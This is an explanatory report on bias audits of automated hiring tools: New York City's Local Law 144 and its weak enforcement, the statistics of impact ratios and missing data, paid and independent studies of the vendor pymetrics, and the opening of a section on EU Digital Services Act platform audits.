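New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people, and which "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. One example is a program that ranks applicants by how well their cover letters match the job description. The law covers screening at any stage, including the first sift. It does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. It applies only to jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, and to fully remote jobs attached to an office there.

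The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to decide how much assistance is substantial. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If an employer based its decisions 40% on a résumé score and 30% on each of two interviews, the law would cover the score. If the employer changed only the weights, to a third each, the law would no longer cover it.

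The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2023) objected that the draft rule narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool. Employers also decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and *Null Compliance* found no formal way for anyone to challenge their decision.

### Auditors, notices and fines

The law requires an "independent auditor", and the rule excludes anyone who helped to build, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, so these are commissioned audits as this report uses the term. According to DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city does not approve auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit for its customers, but each employer remains responsible for ensuring that one is done.

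Auditors must compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They do not have to examine age or disability. They normally have to use records of real applicants whom the tool assessed. These records may come from several employers and cover different jobs. If there are too few records, auditors may use "test data" instead, for which the city sets no standards. The calculations require only the outcomes, so an auditor can satisfy the law without running the tool.

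Before using a tool, the employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it starts using the tool. It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to offer one.

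Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Missing notices count as further violations, so the maximum may be higher.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits, so a bad result carries no fine. An employer could publish an audit showing that its tool rejected nearly every Black applicant and keep using the tool without breaking the law's requirements, though federal, state and city laws against discrimination would still apply.

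### The impact ratio

For tools that select people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

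US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. The women in the example just meet it, but if one fewer had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.78. In federal practice, a low ratio leads to further inquiry, and the employer can defend its test by showing that it is job-related. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio and requires no further inquiry.

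Other tools give each applicant a score, and the employer chooses a cut-off. The auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for everyone assessed, and divides it by the highest group rate. One of the city's examples is a "culture fit" score for 92 men and 76 women. In this example, 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

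The median is convenient because the auditor does not need to know the employer's cut-off, but Gerchick and colleagues consider it unrealistic because employers set their own. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, of whom 130 are men, the real selection rates are 13% for men and 7% for women, and the ratio is 0.54.

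The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. Choosing applicants at random would produce a ratio close to 1 in a large enough pool. One commenter on DCWP's draft rule objected that the audit equates bias with differences between groups. Such differences can have other causes, such as a gap in relevant experience among the applicants. A low ratio therefore shouldn't be treated as proof of discrimination, but the ratio is still worth calculating because nobody would otherwise know there was a gap to explain.

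### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The auditor must leave these applicants out of the calculations and report how many there were. The city does not let auditors infer the missing information, for example by guessing a person's race from a surname.

Leaving out people whose group is unknown can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A, 450 of 1,000 in group B, and 100 of 400 whose group is unknown.

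| Where the 400 unknown applicants belong | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Lower group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the city requires | 50.0% | 45.0% | 0.90 (B) |
| All in group B | 50.0% | 39.3% | 0.79 (B) |
| Half in each group | 45.8% | 41.7% | 0.91 (B) |
| All in group A | 42.9% | 45.0% | 0.95 (A) |

The employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.90. If all the unknown applicants belonged to group B, the true ratio would be below four-fifths, and if they all belonged to group A, the tool would favour group B.

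In practice the uncertainty is greater, because employers have to publish only the number of unknown applicants, not how many the tool selected. If all 400 were in group B, that group's selection rate would be 0.64 times group A's if the tool had selected none of them, and 1.21 times group A's if it had selected all of them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report the selection rate for unknown applicants, which would be easy to do. In this example it is 25%, about half the rate for everyone else, and an auditor would want to investigate that difference whatever the applicants' race.

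### Small groups and chance

Even with complete data, luck can push a ratio up or down. If a tool really does advance 50% of men and 40% of women, an auditor needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. A common variant of the formula gives 388 people per group. With 100 people in each group, the chance of detecting the gap falls to about 30%, so a small audit that finds no gap is weak evidence that none exists.

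The city's sample tables contain much smaller groups. In one, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.789 against white men, the most selected group. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. In the "culture fit" example, the highest scoring rate is 75%, shared by a group of 16 Hispanic men and a group of 4 Pacific Islander men. Every other group's ratio in that table is calculated against this rate, which a couple of people could have changed.

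Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and report the group's size and rate. This avoids some meaningless numbers, but it leaves the smallest groups with little protection from the audit. Collecting more data would help. Even when the comparison group is very large, an auditor needs about 190 people from the smaller group to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 40%. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, that requires a pool of about 9,500.

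Large pools have the opposite problem, since a real difference can pass the four-fifths rule. Before accounting for the unknown applicants, groups A and B had a ratio of 0.90, which passes. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in 40 audits. A careful auditor would therefore report both the ratio and a significance test. The city says in its guide that it has set no specific requirement for statistical significance.

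### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers in the first months after enforcement began and looked for the required audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools or may have decided that theirs are not covered. Others may have emailed their notices to candidates, or posted an audit where the students did not find it. An employer could also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. The study calls this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

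Gerchick and colleagues report that the 13 distinct audit reports in the earlier study contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. Either most of the tools do well on this measure, or employers whose tools do badly are not publishing their audits. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

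Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had one.

In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the 96% in the earlier study because a single audit can contain many ratios. The city's first sample audit has 23. If 4% of all ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 61% of audits of that size would contain at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern, as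 one would expect if small sample sizes explain many of them.

Missing data were the larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The researchers calculated how low each ratio could be if every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them all. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Neither figure estimates how many tools have an adverse impact, but even the lower one means that adverse impact cannot be ruled out for more than a quarter of the ratios.

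Many reports also had more basic faults:

- In 54% of the audits, some ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.
- For 86%, the researchers could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool, which the law requires.
- Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a successor that the researchers could find in 2024, although audits expire after a year.
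- Some reports on products from the same vendor, HireVue, appeared to share results, although different employers had posted them. The rule allows shared data, but readers could not tell how much came from the employer they were interested in.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data. At least one auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not measure the tool. In another set of test data, every group had the same selection rate.

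Despite these weaknesses, some companies presented their audits as proof that their tools were unbiased. One vendor announced that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

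### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office checks state and local agencies, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The consultancy DCI described the findings in Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and the law firm DLA Piper described them in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Both firms benefit if employers expect tougher enforcement, because DCI sells bias audits and DLA Piper sells legal advice. Their accounts agree on the main figures.

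City staff reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody had confirmed the violations, so the state may have counted some acceptable practices. But the city's review was careless. According to DLA Piper, staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

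All 32 companies had published something, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing. The city relied on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. When the state's auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. A helpline worker told one caller to complain to the employer. Better call handling would not fully solve the problem, because applicants who never received a notice are unlikely to know that a tool assessed them.

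*Null Compliance* stated that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the city was allowed to look for violations itself and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the city's choices contributed to the shortage of cases as much as the law's wording did.

### How the city and employers replied

The department told the Comptroller that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints, which is reasonable for a city agency with many other laws to enforce. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This point is weak, because an agency that receives few complaints and seldom looks for violations would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

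It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better records, closer reviews of published audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why there are so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

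Employers' objections mostly date from before the law took effect. At a January hearing, one witness asked the city to accept audits by a company's own experts if they had not helped develop or use the tool (DCWP, 2023). The witness argued that such experts understand the system better than outside auditors in a young industry. This usual argument for internal audits would be stronger if the law required auditors to examine how a tool works, but dividing one selection rate by another takes little inside knowledge. The final rule kept the ban on auditors who work for the employer.

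Since the Comptroller's audit, lawyers have advised employers to check their own compliance. DLA Piper suggests a "privileged" (legally confidential) review of existing bias audits. Such a review may well correct mistakes before they harm applicants, but the public would not learn what the mistakes were.

### What changed in 2026

The law itself did not change. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* linked to the 2021 law without mentioning any amendment, and still listed the July 2023 start of enforcement as upcoming. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them, but adds no duties for private employers.

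The department has changed more than the law. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner early in the year. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws. This would suit Local Law 144, whose main weakness so far has been enforcement, but the department's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions.

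The City Council is considering further AI bills. Tomkowitz (2026) presented the US Chamber of Commerce's objections in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, arguing in part that the city should define its standards before enforcing them. Local Law 144 illustrates the point, since auditors still have no standard for test data or statistical significance.

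The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. In July the National Law Review reported that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026, and by October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York City's audits could continue without the guidelines because the city's own rule defines the impact ratio, but readers would lose the four-fifths rule as the official benchmark they usually use to judge that ratio.

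The race and sex categories that auditors must compare are more vulnerable, because Local Law 144 does not list them. It refers to the categories that employers are "required" to report to the federal government on the EEO-1 form. EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that form, and Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the agency voted on 8 December to end the reporting requirement. An employer might now argue that no categories are left to audit. The city could reply that the law adopted the categories as they stood in 2021, but writing them into the law would be safer.

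## pymetrics, from a paid audit to an independent study

New York City's law lets the vendor or employer choose the auditor, and lets the auditor combine data from many employers. Two studies of the screening company pymetrics show why both provisions matter. In 2020, pymetrics paid university researchers to audit its software, and they concluded that the software had passed. The company later gave other researchers records of about four million job applications, and in 2026 they reported that dozens of its models had disadvantaged Black or Asian applicants.

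### Games instead of résumés

Applicants to a pymetrics client play online games on a computer or phone. The 12 core games come from psychological studies, and nobody wins or loses them. The software records how each person plays to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how the company builds a model for each job:

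1. The employer picks 50 to 100 current employees who do the job well, and they play the games.
2. A data scientist at pymetrics trains a model to tell these employees apart from a sample of other players.
3. The data scientist tests the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who gave their race and sex. If any group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, the software looks for another combination of game results that predicts well and passes the test.
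4. If no model passes, the company works with the employer to choose different employees, or abandons the model.

Applicants then receive a score, and the employer usually sees them sorted into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended".

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) told customers that it "proactively" debiases each algorithm. In practice, it rejects models that fail a test. That is a sensible precaution, but a model that passes has met the four-fifths rule only for the people in the bias group and only at the cut-offs the company checked, normally the 50th and 70th percentiles. Applicants for a particular job may play the games differently from the bias group.

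### What the company and the auditors agreed

Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, led the 2020 audit. Under its contract with the university, pymetrics paid $104,465 in three equal installments. The last installment was due within 30 days of the project's end, and the final report within 60 days. Wilson and his colleagues say they received all the money before delivering their findings, so the company could not withhold payment over a bad result.

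The contract gave pymetrics 30 days to review any proposed publication. The company could remove trade secrets and have its fixes described alongside any negative findings, but it could not edit the findings or stop their release. Wilson also had to promise not to work for a competitor. In return, pymetrics could use the university's name in a press release about the audit, which it could distribute "for marketing purposes".

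The auditors posted the contract, the budget and the non-compete agreement online, and Wilson's online *Algorithm Audits* provides the final report. At pymetrics' request, the report omits a section on how the company trains its models. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the academic paper, which states that they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

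This was a commissioned audit with white-box access. The auditors received the source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, which are documents where data scientists run code and record the results. One notebook was a blank template and seven came from finished projects, one of which included its full data. The company drew five of the seven at random, so the auditors had to trust that the sample was fair. They later watched an employee build and release a model, which confirmed that the notebooks matched normal practice. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run.

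### What the auditors found

The audit asked five questions about the company's claim that its models obey the four-fifths rule.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the rule as the company's documents describe? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No, nor obvious substitutes such as postal codes |
| Could an employer's bad data get a biased model past the test? | The auditors tried to do this and failed |
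| Could a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model? | The software would not stop it, but staff must complete a checklist of over 100 questions and a second data scientist must review the work |
| Does the way pymetrics fills gaps in the data distort the test? | Gaps were more common in some groups, but other ways of filling them hardly changed the ratios |

On this basis, the auditors said they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to the limits they had listed.

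One of those limits was that the auditors could not check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. The group contained only players who had volunteered their race and sex, and those players had applied to whichever employers happened to be clients. The company supplied an internal study and some summary figures, which the auditors found reassuring but not conclusive. Pymetrics also said it retested models on real applicants after launch and replaced any that failed. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard but did not audit it.

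### Was the audit too narrow?

The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups. They did not test combined groups such as Black women, and they did not ask whether the games predict job performance. Passing the four-fifths rule was therefore little evidence to employers that the product was worth buying.

Wilson and colleagues defend the audit's narrow scope. They argue that an auditor needs clear criteria in advance, and that the four-fifths rule came from regulators. As computer scientists, they were not qualified to judge psychological tests, though they urged pymetrics to publish its evidence on the games. The company had been interested in testing combinations of race and sex, but federal regulators did not require this, and choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might have exposed the company to a legal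 challenge.

They also defend taking the money. They argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and universities would rely on graduate students' free labour. They also say that paying the university instead of the auditors added a layer of oversight.

These are good answers to the suspicion that pymetrics bought a favourable verdict, but weaker answers to the complaint that the audit served as marketing, because a customer may hear "passed an independent audit" without reading the list of exclusions. Sarah Bana, an economist who worked on the later study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that people who read that a product has been audited "tend to take that finding at face value".

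The word "audit" did not help customers judge hiring tools, because vendors used it for different kinds of checks. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) compared three vendors that all said they had been through an AI audit. Computer scientists had tested pymetrics' engineering, consultancies had assessed bias and validity at HireVue, and an outside firm had checked the vocabulary of Humanly's chatbot for offensive terms.

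Wilson's team was far more open than most paid auditors, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountability done well. That praise is fair for how the team conducted the audit, but it does not extend to what happened to applicants, which the audit did not measure.

### A second paid audit, in 2023

After New York City began to require bias audits, pymetrics, by then owned by the hiring-software company Harver, hired the auditing firm BABL AI. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications from 2022. For the audit, pymetrics ran the calculations itself, and BABL AI inspected samples of the data, observed some of the analysis and interviewed staff.

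The tables combine all the models in the data. The impact ratio relative to white applicants was 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants. The tables leave out about 200,000 people whose race and sex were unknown, nearly a third of the total. BABL AI gave an overall verdict of "PASS".

That verdict meant the company had tested its software adequately, not that the software was fair. Under BABL AI's criteria, even a ratio below 0.8 could pass if the company justified it. The summary also states that the audit did not certify the model as free of bias.

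The published figures contain contradictions. The table that divides applicants by both race and sex includes about 237,000 men, but the table for sex alone lists only 198,000. Someone may have swapped the labels for men and women in one of them. The selection rate for all Black applicants, 50.7%, is also lower than the rates for Black men (53.0%) and Black women (56.3%). This could be correct only if Black applicants who did not state their sex almost never passed. Neither problem seems large enough to push a ratio below 0.8, but readers can find both with simple arithmetic, and the auditor's job was to check such figures.

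### Four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) name pymetrics as the vendor they studied in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The company provided the data voluntarily. The agreement, which the researchers published, includes no payment for the research. Like the 2020 contract, it gives pymetrics 30 days to review a paper and remove confidential information, but no power to veto or rewrite the results. The main difference from 2020 was that Bommasani's team saw how pymetrics' models had scored real applicants, whereas Wilson's team had seen how the company built them.

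Across all applications, the gaps between racial and ethnic groups were modest. The models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, close to BABL AI's figure and well above the four-fifths threshold.

The researchers then calculated the ratios separately for each position, because US guidelines on discrimination apply to individual jobs. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Running hundreds of such tests produces some false alarms, so they also applied a correction designed to limit these to about 5% of the positions flagged.

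| Group | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, the number of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants rose to 136. With the correction, about 17% of computing and mathematical positions had such an impact, compared with only 3% of sales positions.

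The last column includes successful applications, so it does not show that the software wrongly rejected a quarter of Black applicants. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, and many succeeded. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for each position, another 11,513 of these applications would have succeeded. That is 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants, and an average gap of 29 percentage points at the affected positions (11,513 ÷ 39,986). For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

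The study also tested the combinations of race and sex that the 2020 audit had left out. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions that had an adverse impact on Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35%. These percentages are higher partly because the comparison is stricter, since the highest selection rate is likely to rise when there are more groups.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers think they undercounted the harm because they had to leave out many applicants and every position with fewer than 30 people who gave their race. This is plausible for the total number of people affected, but the missing applicants could raise or lower the ratio for any single position.

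### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio of lower to higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, with white applicants at a disadvantage in job 1 and Black applicants at a disadvantage in job 2. Pooling the figures hides both disparities and shows perfect equality.

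Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article by the researchers, explains their result with a similar example, in which warehouse jobs offset finance jobs. But opposite gaps probably explain only part of the pymetrics result, since just four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling can also hide a few bad models among many acceptable ones. If the models for nine equally popular jobs recommend 58% of white and 56% of Black applicants, and the model for a tenth recommends 58% and 30%, the pooled ratio is 0.92, even though the tenth job's ratio is 0.52.

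Pooling can also create a gap that no individual job has. Suppose an algorithm recommends 80% of applicants for job A and 20% for job B, regardless of race. If three-quarters of white applicants apply for job A, three-quarters of Black applicants apply for job B, and the rest apply for the other job, the pooled rates are 65% for white applicants and 35% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.54. A vendor's pooled ratio can therefore understate or overstate the disparity within individual jobs.

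There is still a case for reporting a pooled figure. Many jobs attract too few applicants for a separate test, and pooling can reveal a small gap that runs through all of a vendor's models. An auditor with enough data should publish both the pooled figure and a figure for each job. BABL AI did not break New York's rules by pooling, but Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately.

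### Rejection by every employer

When someone applies to several companies that use pymetrics, the assessments are not fully independent. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models that each served more than one employer, so a person who applied to employers sharing a model would receive the same score for each.

Of the people who applied to four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10% from all four. Of those who applied to ten, it recommended rejecting 4%, or about 21 of 522 people, from all ten. On average, the models rejected about 42% of applications for a position. If the decisions had been unrelated, only about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be expected to be rejected from all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and also found far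 more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

They attribute the excess to employers' shared dependence on one vendor. As a check, they looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as expected by chance.

The comparison is less convincing than it looks because that experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one may fail everywhere even if every employer decides alone. Suppose that half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and that each employer independently rejects 20% of the strong ones and 64% of the weak ones. The average rejection rate is again 42%, but about 8.5% of people who apply to four employers will be rejected by all of them. The researchers acknowledge that they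 had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding. The reused scores prove that a shared vendor links some decisions, but the study cannot show how much of the repeated rejection results from that link.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and obtained usable results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models, but few people apply for hundreds of jobs. When the researchers limited each person to jobs that similar applicants had sought, a person had to apply for 25 to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been unrelated.

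Only 16% of the people in the data applied more than once through pymetrics, so its models could not have rejected the other 84% repeatedly. Repeated rejection could matter more where one vendor dominates a profession.

### The vendor's response

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment. Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* (2026) says its reporters could not reach pymetrics either. An earlier analysis by the company's own researchers had found no gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny, but it had pooled the results.

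The company could make several reasonable points in its defence, though none explains why the recommendation rates for Black and Asian applicants were so low for particular jobs. Adverse impact does not prove that an employer broke the law. The study did not cover final hiring decisions, and it could not determine whether the models picked good employees or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. Some clients used finer categories than "recommend" and "do not recommend". The data end in 2022, a few months after pymetrics was sold, so they may not describe the current product.

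### Do the two studies contradict each other?

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Wilson and colleagues asked whether pymetrics ran the test it said it ran before releasing a model. Bommasani and colleagues asked what happened when real people applied. A model could pass Black players in the bias group at 90% of the white rate but Black applicants for an engineering job at 70%, because the people who apply for that job differ from the people in the bias group. Wilson's team had warned of this weakness.

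Bommasani and colleagues suggest on the study's website that earlier research found little adverse impact because it pooled the vendor's data, and they link to the 2021 paper. That description fits the company's own analysis but not the audit, which examined code and tested individual models.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the final audit report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, goes too far in one sentence, which says that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". The claim can stand if it refers to the bias group, but if it refers to applicants, the later study contradicts it for dozens of positions.

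The company's retesting after launch should have caught such models. It may have caught some, since the data cover four years and do not show which models pymetrics later withdrew. It may also have missed them or applied a different test. Nobody outside the company has audited this retesting, although it is the most important safeguard in the 2020 report.

Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that an audit should cover a system's input data, model, training and deployment. By that standard, pymetrics needed both studies. The paid auditors could have explained how a bad model arose, but they did not look for one among real applicants. The independent study found bad models, but its researchers could not see how staff had built them.

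### Who checks a paid auditor?

"Audit-washing" means using an audit to make a system look safer or fairer than the audit has shown. It resembles greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental record. It can happen without the auditor lying, if the company chooses a question with a favorable answer and customers overlook how narrow it is.

The usual safeguards deal mainly with the auditor's honesty. BABL AI states that its fee does not depend on its verdict and that it follows the independence rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that tightened company auditing. Its lead auditors also hold certificates in New York bias audits from ForHumanity, a private body. These protections are worthwhile, but they did not prevent the contradictory tables or require a separate result for each job. BABL AI noted that auditors had no generally accepted standards to follow, and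 it wrote its own criteria.

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, considered how to make auditors more accountable. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, uses the paper's distinction between first-, second- and third-party audits, meaning internal, commissioned and independent audits. Readers can use this distinction to see whose incentives to consider. Both of pymetrics' paid audits would count as second-party audits, however independent the auditors felt.

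The survey called for audits against clearly defined standards, publication of the main findings so that others can review them, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly including accreditation. Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?* highlights further proposals to collect reports of real-world harm and to consult communities at risk early in the process.

Publication would have helped most with the 2023 audit, since outsiders can find errors in a table only if they can see it. Reports of harm would have been less useful to pymetrics' applicants. A rejected person sees only one decision, and someone would have to compare thousands of results to find that the software recommends other groups more often for the same job.

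Accreditation could remove careless auditors, and a register could give customers somewhere to complain about them. Neither would have widened the scope of the 2020 audit, whose auditors were skilled and candid. That would have required a public standard setting the minimum questions, so that a company could not leave out real applicants or report only a pooled ratio. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* likewise argues that algorithms can make hiring fairer but that nothing guarantees this without meaningful standards.

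The Stanford-led team's study depended on pymetrics choosing to share its records, and the team fears that the result will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They want legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right to such data, as the EU has done for the largest online platforms. Their agreement with pymetrics granted access only until the end of 2025 and required them to delete the data within a day of its expiry. Anyone who now wants to check the 82 positions would need the company's permission.

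## Yearly audits of large platforms under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit and publish the results. It also gives researchers a legal right to some of the companies' data. The DSA therefore relies less on companies' goodwill than the pymetrics study did.

These rules apply to services used each month by at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) lists social networks such as TikTok and X, online shops such as AliExpress and Zalando, and several pornography sites. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026.

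### From risk assessment to fine

The Act sets out a chain of duties:

1. The platform assesses the "systemic risks" of its service once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must then take measures to reduce the risks.
2. The platform hires and pays an outside auditor to check whether it has met its duties under the Act, including those in the first step.
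3. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty and on the service overall, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". As Google explains in its response to its second audit, an opinion with comments or a negative one should come with recommendations and, where applicable, a timetable.
4. The platform replies in an "audit implementation report". It must either adopt the recommendations or explain why it will not.
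5. The platform sends the assessment, audit and reply to regulators and publishes them, leaving out confidential material.
6. The Commission can demand more information, open an investigation, announce preliminary findings and finally impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, so these are commissioned audits in this report's terms, although the Act calls them independent. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty, and the Commission must establish a breach itself before it can impose a fine.

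### Why systemic risks are hard to audit

The Act's list of systemic risks covers the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, and public security. It also covers gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. These risks can come from a service's design, including its algorithms, or from how people use it.

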